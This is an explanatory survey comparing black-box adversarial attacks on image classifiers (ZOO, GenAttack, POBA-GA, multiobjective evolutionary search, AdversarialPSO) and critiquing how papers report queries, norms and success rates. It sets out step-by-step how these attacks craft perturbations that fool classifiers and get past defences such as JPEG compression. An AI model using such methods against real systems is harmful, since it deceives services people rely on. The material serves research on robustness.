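# Population-based gradient-free attacks on classifiers compared with decision-boundary attacks

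## How black-box attacks on classifiers work and how they are measured

An image classifier takes an image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, though a person would still classify it correctly. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after faint noise is added. Logistic regression and tree-based classifiers also have this weakness (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*).

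An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand. If the image shows a bagel, any answer except "bagel" counts as success for an untargeted attack, but an attack with the target "piano" must produce "piano". With a thousand classes, a targeted attack has one acceptable answer instead of 999, so it usually needs far more queries.

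Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet contains photographs, and its standard benchmark has a thousand classes. Inception-v3, a widely attacked ImageNet network, takes inputs of 299 × 299 pixels. A greyscale pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three (red, green and blue), so an attacker can vary 784 numbers in an MNIST image, 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image and 268,203 in an image for Inception-v3.

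### What scores and labels give away

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient, the list of slopes that gives, for each input value, how fast the output changes with it. That is the white-box setting, and finding adversarial examples there is comparatively easy. A black-box attacker has no parameters and can only submit inputs and read the answers. Each input submitted and answered is one query. (Some black-box attackers instead build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they carry over to the real one. Those transfer attacks lie outside the comparison made here.)

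Services differ in how much information they return for each query. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish three levels. Some systems, such as a face-recognition tool that reports match or no match, return only a label. Many commercial services return scores for the few most likely classes. Others return a score for every class. Most score-based attacks assume this full set of scores, but deployed services with thousands of classes seldom offer it.

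Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and the attacker brightens one patch, which moves the scores to 0.68 and 0.27. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, and can keep it and try another. Score-based attacks commonly track the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and lower it until it falls below zero. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Labels become informative only at the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

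This explains why the two families start from different kinds of input. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, score-based attacks start from a correctly classified input and label-only attacks start from a misclassified one. The Boundary Attack, the first prominent label-only method, established this starting point for label-only attacks.

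Existing attacks that use more information are not always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to a service that returns only the top class and its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly outperformed the only earlier method for that setting, but over most of that range it performed worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

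### Three sizes for one perturbation

Papers measure perturbations with three norms. L0 is the number of changed values, L2 the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ the largest change to any single value. Take a greyscale image of just three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and three ways of altering it:

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04) | 2 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
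| (0.06, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 3 | 0.052 | 0.03 |

The L2 in the top row is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Each row is the smallest change on only one of the three measures, so "a smaller perturbation" is ambiguous unless the norm is specified.

Papers can compute the same norm differently. In a colour image, L0 may count changed values or changed pixels. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes an attack whose distance counts a pixel once, however many of its three colour values change. Some papers divide L2 by the number of input values, which makes the reported figure thousands of times smaller than the plain Euclidean length. An L∞ of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness.

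### Any error nearby, or the nearest error

The attacks in this literature mostly solve one of two problems. Write x for the original and x* for the altered input.

In the fixed-ball problem, the experimenter sets a limit ε and the attack searches for any misclassified x* with ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no value changes by more than ε. The attack stops when it finds one. The nearest-error problem has no such limit. The attack minimises the distance between x and x* while keeping x* misclassified, and it continues until the queries run out because there is rarely a way to prove that the minimum has been found. Zheng and colleagues give the first problem as the general form of score-based attacks (for L2 as well as L∞) and the second as that of label-only attacks, although this pairing is a convention in the field rather than a requirement.

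In the fixed-ball problem, the maximum perturbation size is set in advance. An attack run with ε = 0.05 produces perturbations of about 0.05 because its objective doesn't favor smaller ones, even though an easy image may well have an adversarial example at 0.01. In the nearest-error problem, the attack searches for the smallest perturbation it can find, and the size shrinks as the attacker makes more queries, so a published distance can't be interpreted without the number of queries used to reach it.

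The norms usually differ too, and one can't be converted into the other without the perturbation itself. If all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input move by 0.05, L∞ is 0.05 and L2 is 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. If a single value moves from 0 to 1, L2 is 1 and L∞ is also 1, the largest L∞ possible.

Success rates have the same problem. A boundary method starts from an image that is already misclassified, so it counts as successful from the first step if misclassification is the only criterion, even though the image may look nothing like the original. Its success rate is comparable with that of population-based attacks only if there is a maximum distance from the original, and papers do not always set one. Mahmood and Rathbun note that the label-only attack qFool produced less distortion than the Boundary Attack at equal numbers of queries, but that the qFool paper gave no overall success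 rate. A fair test fixes a norm and a maximum distance, then records how many queries each attack needs to find an adversarial example within that distance. Even this test favours whichever attack suits the norm. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, gradient-estimating attacks are better at minimising perturbations against deep networks, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under fixed limits, especially in L∞.

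### ZOO and the price of a gradient

The early population methods measured themselves against ZOO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built by taking a strong white-box attack and replacing its exact gradient with an estimate from queries. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone. ZOO minimises

‖x* − x‖₂² + c · f(x*),

where the first term is the squared L2 size and f measures how far the attack still is from success. For a targeted attack, f is the log of the highest score among the other classes minus the log of the target's score, and it stays at zero once the target leads. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, and on the raw scale the movements of the rest would all but vanish. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful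 one.

To estimate the slope along one input value, ZOO raises that value by h = 0.0001, queries, lowers it by the same amount from the original, queries again, and divides the difference in f by 2h. Every coordinate thus costs two queries. For Inception-v3 one full gradient costs

299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries,

and an attack may need hundreds of such steps. At the price that *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) gives for Google's image service, $1.50 per thousand queries, a single step would come to about $800.

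ZOO estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen coordinates at a time, using 256 queries, then updates those coordinates and picks again. For ImageNet, it also reduces the search space by optimising a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values (3,072 in all) and enlarging it to full size by interpolation. On hard images, it moves to finer grids when progress stalls and samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already large.

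On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in every untargeted attack and in 98.9% and 96.8% of targeted ones, respectively, with L2 perturbation sizes close to those of the white-box attack it imitates. In untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet images, it succeeded 88.9% of the time within 1,500 rounds, using up to 384,000 queries per image, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. Its mean L2 perturbation there was 1.20, against 0.37 for the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack, to get one image of a bagel classified as a grand piano. It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries at 256 per round, and it failed without the step from coarse to finer grids.

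ZOO is easy to beat on query count because it keeps querying after its first success to shrink the L2 size of the perturbation. On the two small datasets, it also repeats the whole run up to nine times to find a good c, which allows 9 × 1,000 × 256, or about 2.3 million, queries for one CIFAR-10 image. Its results tables list minutes per attack instead of queries, and later papers have reported conflicting query counts for it. Perturbation sizes are also hard to match. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets its L∞ limits to the mean L∞ size of ZOO's successful examples, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets. This puts both attacks on the same scale, but ZOO does not try to keep L∞ small.

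### How query counts mislead

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists three criteria for judging an attack: success rate, number of queries and perturbation size. Improving one at the expense of another is easy, and the most common way to hide this trade-off is to average queries over successful attacks only. The images on which an attack fails are generally the difficult ones, and this average omits the queries used on them.

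The correction is simple. Let s be the success rate, q the mean number of queries over successes, and B the query budget, after which an unfinished attack counts as failed. If failed attacks use up the whole budget, the mean cost per attacked image is

sq + (1 − s)B.

Suppose two attacks each have a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 95% of images with a mean of 2,000 queries per success, and attack B succeeds on 60% with a mean of 800. Counting only successes, A uses two and a half times as many queries as B. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, A averages 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 2,400 queries per image and B averages 0.60 × 800 + 0.40 × 10,000 = 4,480. B's mean per success may be low because it succeeded only on the easy images. B's overall average also depends on its budget, because a larger budget adds queries to each remaining failure and turns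 some failures into successes that take many queries. Comparing averages from different budgets therefore requires care, even when they include failures.

Papers differ in whether they average query counts over successful attacks only or over all attacks. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* reports both averages and describes the one over successes as more useful. That average measures how many queries a successful attack takes, but it cannot be used to rank attacks with different success rates. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports query statistics for successful attacks only in its main results, then repeats them in a supplement, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

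Papers also differ in whether they report the mean or the median number of queries. Five successful attacks that take 200, 300, 400, 500 and 8,600 queries have a median of 400 and a mean of 2,000. The median describes the typical image, while the mean reflects the total for the whole batch and can be dominated by one difficult image. Such long tails are common in query attacks, so comparing one paper's median with another's mean can suggest a fivefold advantage where none exists. The formula above requires the mean, so the median over successes that Alzantot and colleagues report cannot be used in it. If failures are counted at the full query budget, the median equals the budget for any attack that succeeds on fewer than half the images, whether the success rate is 10% or 45%.

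### Searching with a population

Population-based search does not estimate slopes, so it avoids the queries ZOO needs to do so. It keeps several altered copies of the same image as candidates and ranks them by fitness, a number usually computed from the classifier's scores. It then makes new candidates from the old ones and repeats. A genetic algorithm combines parts of good candidates and adds random changes. Particle swarm optimisation moves each candidate towards the best positions found so far, and an artificial bee colony concentrates its trials around the more promising candidates. These methods do not require the classifier's output to vary smoothly with its input, so they still apply to models that have no usable gradient. The attacker makes one query for each new candidate evaluated. A round of ten new candidates therefore takes ten queries, compared with ZOO's 256, but it yields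 only a ranking of those ten and no direction in which to move. A larger population tests more alterations per round and requires proportionally more queries.

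## GenAttack: a genetic algorithm guided by scores

GenAttack applies a genetic algorithm to the targeted, fixed-ball problem. It needs a score for every class. It stops as soon as it finds an image that the classifier assigns to the target class and that differs from the original by at most δ in any value. Several later papers use GenAttack as the baseline for genetic attacks.

### One generation

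The attack makes N copies of the original image and adds a random number between −δ and δ to every value of every copy. It submits the copies to the classifier and computes a fitness for each,

F(x) = log pₜ − log Σ pⱼ,

where pₜ is the target class's score and the sum runs over all the other classes. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the sum equals 1 − pₜ and the fitness is the logarithm of the target's odds. As in ZOO, the logarithm keeps progress visible while the target's score is close to zero: a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds as much fitness as a rise from 0.1 to about 0.53.

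The candidate with the highest fitness is the elite member. If the classifier assigns it to the target class, the attack ends. Otherwise the elite member passes unchanged into the next generation, so the best fitness cannot fall, and N − 1 children take the remaining places. For each child the attack draws two parents at random. The chance of drawing candidate i is the softmax of the fitness values,

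exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fₖ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours the best candidates. The child takes each of its values from one parent or the other (crossover). Then each value has a probability ρ of receiving extra random noise between −αδ and αδ (mutation). Finally, the attack clips any value that has moved more than δ from the original back to the limit.

This example uses an input of four values, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.40), with δ = 0.10, τ = 1 and a population of three. The target scores below are invented.

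| Candidate | Change to the four values | Target's score | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.08, −0.03, 0.05, −0.06) | 0.10 | −2.20 | 27% |
| B | (−0.04, 0.09, 0.02, 0.07) | 0.20 | −1.39 | 60% |
| C | (0.01, −0.07, −0.09, 0.03) | 0.05 | −2.94 | 13% |

B is the elite member and survives. Suppose the first draw selects B and A as parents, and the child takes its third value from A and the rest from B, giving (−0.04, 0.09, 0.05, 0.07). Mutation adds 0.04 to the second value, and clipping reduces the resulting 0.13 to 0.10, so the child is the input (0.16, 0.60, 0.75, 0.47). The second draw has a 36% chance of selecting B twice. Crossing B with itself reproduces B, so the child can differ only through mutation, which might add 0.06 to the first value. The next generation consists of B and the two children. If the first child gets a target score of 0.35, it becomes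 the new elite member.

The crossover rule that Alzantot and colleagues print has a flaw. It takes each value from the first parent with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂). But fitness is positive only when the target's score exceeds one half, and by then the attack has already succeeded. During the search both numbers are negative and the ratio favours the weaker parent. In the example, B would contribute only 39% of the values in a cross with A. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, includes a reimplementation that weights the parents by their selection probabilities instead, which would give B 69%. (It also uses a plain difference of scores as the fitness, without logarithms.)

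### A population of six

Doubling the population reduces the total number of queries only if it more than halves the number of generations. Alzantot and colleagues tried several population sizes on 20 images, a small sample for choosing a setting. They chose a population of six as a compromise, because larger populations finished in fewer generations but used more queries in each. Six is small for the field, since other genetic attacks on ImageNet use populations of 50.

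With six candidates per generation, the median MNIST attack of 996 queries corresponds to 996 / 6 = 166 generations, and the median CIFAR-10 attack of 804 queries to 134. The MindSpore code counts all six queries in every generation, including the one for the elite member. If the classifier is deterministic, that query is redundant, and an implementation could store the elite member's scores and make only five.

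Crossover and mutation both make large changes at the settings used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The mutation probability is 0.05 and α is 1, so mutation adds new noise to about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 child, and the noise on each value can be as large as the full permitted change.

### Results on undefended classifiers

For the main test, Alzantot and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, and gave each image a random target class. GenAttack could make up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to a million on ImageNet. The medians cover only successful attacks.

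| Dataset and network | L∞ limit | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The ratios above 2,000 on the small datasets overstate GenAttack's advantage, because ZOO keeps querying after its first success, while GenAttack stops.

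A fairer comparison in the same paper sets GenAttack against two methods that estimate gradients with fewer queries than ZOO, and counts queries to the first success for all three. On Inception-v3 the median was 11,081 for GenAttack, 13,099 for AutoZOOM, which estimates slopes along random directions, and 14,737 for an attack based on natural evolution strategies. GenAttack therefore needed 15% and 25% fewer queries than the other two. AutoZOOM's perturbations were also far larger, with an L∞ of 0.75, while the evolution-strategies attack kept to the same L∞ of 0.05 as GenAttack and had a slightly smaller L2 size. GenAttack's lead over these gradient estimators was modest, and it rests on medians from one network.

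GenAttack did less well in an independent test. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared it with four other score-based attacks at equal L∞ limits, with 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. The two most effective attacks, Parsimonious and Square, do not use a population and consider only perturbations that move values by the full limit, up or down. GenAttack's starting noise moves values by only half the limit on average. A smaller change has no advantage in the fixed-ball problem, so a search that starts well inside the ball leaves some of its permitted perturbation unused.

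### Searching a coarser image

The basic genetic algorithm also reached 100% success on Inception-v3, but with a median of 97,493 queries. Two additions reduced the median to 11,081.

The first is search-space reduction. As in ZOO, the attack evolves a coarse grid of noise and then enlarges it. Alzantot and colleagues give the grid's size as 96, presumably 96 × 96 pixels in three colours. That would reduce the number of values to search from 268,203 to 27,648, with each grid point controlling a patch of roughly 3 × 3 pixels. The enlargement is bilinear, so each new value is a weighted average of the nearest grid points. An average of numbers between −δ and δ also lies in that range, so the enlarged perturbation stays within the L∞ limit. However, neighbouring pixels can no longer change independently, and Alzantot and colleagues attribute the slightly larger L2 size in the comparison above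 to this restriction.

A population of six can sample only a tiny part of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Reducing the number of dimensions avoids the need for a larger population. Ughi and colleagues distinguish this approach from ZOO's other way of simplifying the search, which is to optimise a small batch of values at a time. The order of the batches matters. In tests of their own attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting with the pixels whose surroundings have the most contrast worked better than a random order.

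The second addition is adaptive mutation. A counter k increases by one whenever the elite member fails to improve for 100 consecutive generations, and the mutation settings shrink with it:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

Early on, about half of a child's values mutate, each by up to 40% of the limit. These mutations explore quickly but disrupt good candidates, so GenAttack makes them rarer and smaller when progress stalls. The mutation probability reaches its minimum only after 16 stalls, or at least 1,600 generations without improvement. At six queries per generation, the median successful attack on Inception-v3 lasted about 1,850 generations in total, so it probably ended before the probability reached its minimum.

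The comparison switches on both additions together, so the drop from 97,493 to 11,081 queries doesn't show how much each contributed. In a separate test, the adaptive mutation rate needed fewer queries than fixed rates, but that test did not isolate the effect of resizing.

### Defended classifiers

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other networks to a network's training data. It was designed to resist transfer attacks, not direct query attacks. Against a network trained this way, on the same 100 ImageNet images and targets, GenAttack succeeded 95% of the time with a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as for the undefended network. The version without the two additions succeeded 93% of the time with 163,995 queries, and ZOO succeeded 6% of the time.

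Other defences alter each incoming image before it reaches the classifier. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and total variance minimisation deletes a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest.

| Defence | L∞ limit | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: median queries |
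|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 5,888 × 32 | not tested | not tested |

The limits on permitted change in the second and third rows are three times the one used on undefended networks. The success rates therefore understate the effect of JPEG compression. Even with the higher limit, GenAttack failed more often than it did without a defence and needed over four times as many queries on CIFAR-10.

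The last row includes a factor of 32 because Alzantot and colleagues queried every candidate 32 times and averaged the fitness. The defence deletes different pixels each time, so the same image gets different scores on repeated queries, and a single score may rank a poor candidate above a good one. Averaging reduces this random error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. One generation of six candidates then takes 192 queries, and the median attack about 188,000. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target class three times in a row. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%.

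### Does avoiding gradients defeat gradient masking?

Some defences use gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them, for instance by making the output constant over small intervals. Alzantot and colleagues argue that GenAttack is immune to gradient masking because the attack never computes or estimates a gradient, and because its population explores several places at once.

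Bit-depth reduction shows why this is plausible. Removing three of the usual eight bits leaves 32 levels of brightness, about 0.03 apart. ZOO estimates a slope by comparing two images that differ by 0.0002 in one value. Rounding nearly always makes them identical, so the estimated slope is zero. GenAttack's changes are often larger than the gap between levels, so they survive rounding and alter the scores. ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images against this defence and on none against JPEG compression.

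That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ZOO managed only 18% even with no defence. The difficulty in the bit-depth example also comes from the tiny step, so it would affect any method that relied on one. A gradient estimator that compares larger changes to the whole image could get past the rounding too, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment shows that GenAttack can beat these defences, but not whether it does so because it avoids gradients.

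GenAttack still depends on the scores. If small changes to the input leave them almost unchanged, or move them erratically, the fitness ranking gives selection little information. *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) provides a relevant test by attacking both ordinary networks and binarised ones, whose internal weights and signals can only be +1 or −1. Binarised networks have no useful exact gradient, so training them requires an approximation. If the lack of a useful gradient were their only protection, GenAttack should have fooled them as easily as ordinary networks.

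GenAttack succeeded far less often against binarised networks than against an ordinary one. After 200 generations on ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, an ordinary ResNet18 network gave the attacker's target class for 14.5% of images, while two binarised versions gave it for 0.6% and 1.5%. Raising the limit to 12 levels increased the rate to 22.4% for the ordinary network, but only to 0.8% and 1.9% for the binarised versions. On CIFAR-10, Vemparala and colleagues likewise found binarised networks much harder for GenAttack to break than full-precision, pruned or distilled ones. They attribute this resistance to the binarised networks' coarse internal values and their reliance on smaller image regions.

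Longer runs might have done better, because 200 generations of six candidates amount to 1,200 queries, far below GenAttack's median on Inception-v3. The binarised networks were also much harder to push into the target class than into error in general. Under the same attack, the first binarised network's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 13.1%, roughly the same proportional loss as the ordinary network's fall from 69.0% to 16.4%. Even so, the defended and undefended networks were not equally easy targets for an attack that uses no gradients.

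### Adding perturbation size to the fitness

GenAttack does not favor smaller perturbations among candidates within the limit. A genetic search can also try to shrink the perturbation, most simply by subtracting a penalty for its size from the fitness. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) does this in a mainly untargeted attack.

Its starting population contains several kinds of random noise that differ in strength and in how many pixels they affect. Crossover uses a random mask to combine the perturbations of two parents into one child, and the complementary mask to produce a second. Mutation multiplies a few values of the perturbation by factors between 0 and 2, so it can erase or double a change but cannot reverse it or alter an unchanged pixel. The best N candidates from the parents and children combined form the next generation, whereas in GenAttack only the best candidate is guaranteed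 to survive.

The fitness begins with the margin P, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. As long as P is negative, the attack has failed and the fitness is P alone. Once a candidate succeeds, its fitness becomes

P − α · Z / Zₘₐₓ,

where Z measures the size of the perturbation and Zₘₐₓ is the largest size in the population at the first success. The weight α has nothing to do with GenAttack's mutation range. Z adds up a contribution from each pixel that follows an S-shaped curve, which Chen, Su and colleagues consider closer to human sight than L2. With their settings for the attack, a change of 0.05 contributes about 0.05, a change of 0.2 contributes 0.45 and a change of 0.4 contributes 0.91.

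They chose α = 3, which makes the penalty severe. P is at most 1, but the penalty for the largest perturbation at the first success is 3. Under the formula as printed, a successful candidate can therefore rank below a failed one, which has no penalty and a fitness of at least −1. An implementation would need an extra rule to keep the successful candidate in that case.

To measure the effect of Z, Chen, Su and colleagues ran the attack on VGG19, an ImageNet network, once with Z in the penalty and once with L2. Both versions succeeded on 96% of images with 5,000 queries. The L2 size per pixel was 0.0000043 with Z and 0.0000057 with L2, so the Z version was about a quarter lower even on the measure that the L2 version was minimising.

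Most of the attack's queries go into this reduction. In the main test on VGG19, it needed 536 queries on average to find its first adversarial example and 3,786 to finish. A longer run with 54,000 queries and α = 10 cut the perturbation to roughly a twentieth of its size in the main test, but also reduced the margin P somewhat. The 536 figure isn't comparable with GenAttack's 11,081, because any wrong class counted as success in that test. When Chen, Su and colleagues set target classes for 50 ImageNet images, the attack succeeded on 80% to 84% of them, depending on the network.

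Another test gave GenAttack only labels. For each candidate, the attack submitted 100 noisy copies and used the share assigned to each class in place of the score. Success on VGG19 fell from 98% to 73%, and queries to the first success rose from 536 to 6,276, about a twelvefold increase, although the accompanying text says about a hundredfold. At 100 queries per candidate, the higher count covers only about 63 candidates, barely more than one generation of 50. Either most of the successes came almost immediately or the reported count omits some queries.

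### Keeping the two aims separate

A penalty on perturbation size requires a weight, and the right weight varies from image to image. Multiobjective evolutionary search avoids the weight by ranking candidates on two measures at once, typically the true class's score and the size of the perturbation, both to be minimized. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose three candidates have true-class scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35 and L2 sizes of 4, 6 and 5. The first dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, from which the attacker picks the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

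*Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) introduced the approach with an algorithm that divides the task into many single-objective problems with different weights. One of its CIFAR-10 experiments minimised both the number of changed pixels and the sum of the absolute changes. On larger images the search has too many values to control, so *PICA* (2021) leaves most pixels fixed and searches only the rest. It minimises the true class's score and the L2 size of the perturbation.

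Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, use the same two objectives on 2,000 ImageNet images. They first use a substitute network to find the regions that matter for classification, and allow changes only there. Their search algorithm is designed for problems in which most values should stay at zero. It also learns a compressed representation of the best candidates so far and breeds some children in that smaller space. With a population of 50 over 200 generations, the attack uses 10,000 queries on every image.

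The attack reduced accuracy to zero on ResNet-101 (from 77.1%) and Inception-v3 (from 78.4%), with mean L2 perturbation sizes of 3.96 and 4.06. The same table's comparison with ZOO is doubtful because the query counts it gives for ZOO, 264,170 and 223,143, may not be new measurements. They also appear in the POBA-GA paper, with the networks swapped.

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with the 2020 method on 30 images. Their attack left no images correctly classified, while the older one left two correctly classified by ResNet-101 and five by Inception-v3. The older attack also added visible noise across the whole picture. In a test on two other standard multiobjective algorithms, using two images, both algorithms fooled both networks but produced larger perturbations than the specialised one. Restricting the search to the important regions also reduced the noise in a test on one image.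 Wang and colleagues did not run a single-objective search over the same restricted pixels, so they did not measure the benefit of the second objective itself.

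## AdversarialPSO: particle swarm search

AdversarialPSO is a score-based attack built on particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a 1995 method that moves its candidates around instead of breeding new ones. Each candidate, called a particle, has a position and a velocity. In an attack on an image classifier, the position is an altered image and the velocity is the change the particle makes to it in the next round. The algorithm records the best position each particle has reached, and the whole swarm shares a record of the best position any particle has reached.

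### One update

For each value in the image, the velocity v and then the position x change as follows:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the particle's own best position and g is the swarm's best. The weights c₁ and c₂ set how strongly each of them attracts the particle, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The inertia term w·v is the part of the old velocity that the particle retains, and it carries particles past positions they have already visited. A particle at the swarm's best position has p = g = x, so both attractions are zero and only inertia keeps it moving.

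The example below follows two values of one particle, with w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6. Each position is a change from the original image.

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.030 | −0.020 |
| Current velocity | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Particle's own best | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Swarm's best | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| Inertia: 0.7 × velocity | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Pull towards own best: 0.6 × distance | −0.012 | 0.006 |
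| Pull towards swarm's best: 0.9 × distance | 0.018 | −0.027 |
| New velocity | 0.020 | −0.014 |
| New position | 0.050 | −0.034 |

The second value had been rising, and the particle's own best was also above it, but the swarm's best was far enough below it to reverse its direction. The attack then queries the classifier with the new image and updates the particle's best and the swarm's best if the fitness has improved.

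### Fitting the swarm to images

AdversarialPSO has two versions. The first alters individual pixel values and produced the most often quoted results. The second, published in 2020, works on blocks of the image.

In the first version, each particle starts as the original image with a small amount added to some of its values, chosen at random. These are 5% of the values on CIFAR-10 (about 154) and 30% on MNIST (about 235). As printed, the algorithm chooses them once for the whole swarm, so the particles start in different places only if the added amounts differ. The swarm has 10 particles on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 20 on ImageNet.

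The fitness rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct class, but a penalty weighted by L2 size lowers it, which discourages particles from changing many values at once. In a test with ten particles, raising the share of altered values from 10% to 100% cut the success rate from 63% to 43% and more than doubled the mean L2 size.

Unlike the equations above, this version uses only the sign of each velocity and moves the value by a fixed step. On CIFAR-10, the step and the L∞ limit are both 0.05. In the example, the first value would go up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.05, and the limit would then stop them at 0.05 and −0.05. A value that starts at its original level can therefore only stay there or move to one of the two extremes. This makes the search more like Parsimonious and Square than like GenAttack, which did worse than both in the tests by Ughi and colleagues.

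Each round also includes some extra trials that take few queries. The attack returns one particle to the original image and moves it a single step towards the swarm's best position, which may reveal an adversarial example with a smaller perturbation. It tests the centre of the swarm for the same reason. It occasionally mutates a particle by changing a random set of values, an operation borrowed from genetic algorithms.

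The search ends when the best fitness passes a set threshold or the rounds run out. In untargeted attacks, it also ends after 20 rounds without improvement. In the reduction stage that follows, the attack halves the remaining changes until the image is no longer misclassified, then undoes the last halving. For example, if a change of 0.08 still causes misclassification when reduced to 0.04 but not to 0.02, the final change is 0.04. This stage uses only the label and, like a decision-boundary attack, moves a misclassified image back towards the original.

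In the 2020 version, the attack divides the image into blocks and gives each particle a different set of them to alter. This reduces the number of values to search, since a 32 × 32 grid holds 1,024 separate values but only 16 blocks of 8 × 8. The attack assigns new blocks and directions in every round and moves to smaller blocks to refine the search. Particles also follow the usual velocity rule. When a move gives negative fitness, the attack tries the opposite move, which the designers found would usually give positive fitness. Comparing opposite moves gives some information about the local slope of the scores, much as ZOO's paired queries do, although this attack never calculates a gradient.

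### Untargeted results

The designers tested the first version on the first 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the first 150 from ImageNet with Inception-v3 as the classifier. The table includes SWISS, a companion attack described below.

| Dataset | AdversarialPSO: success | Mean L2 | Mean queries | SWISS: success | Mean L2 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
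| MNIST | 96.3% | 4.14 | 593 | 100% | 3.43 | 3,043 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 1.41 | 1,224 | 99.8% | 2.32 | 2,457 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 3.83 | 2,833 | 70.7% | 4.93 | 8,429 |

An L2 size of 4.14 on MNIST equals turning about 17 pixels from black to white. The CIFAR-10 figure equals changing all 3,072 values by about 0.026. The query counts are averages for generating an adversarial example, so they appear to leave out failed attacks, which were 18% of attacks on ImageNet.

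These success rates do not come from a fixed ball. Whenever five rounds pass without improvement, the attack doubles both the step and the L∞ limit, so a difficult CIFAR-10 image may receive changes of 0.10, 0.20 or more. The designers also ran the swarm on 100 CIFAR-10 images without this rule, the other added heuristics or the reduction stage:

| Particles | L∞ limit | Success | Mean L2 | Mean queries |
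|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 2.57 | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 2.42 | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 2.40 | 1,618 |
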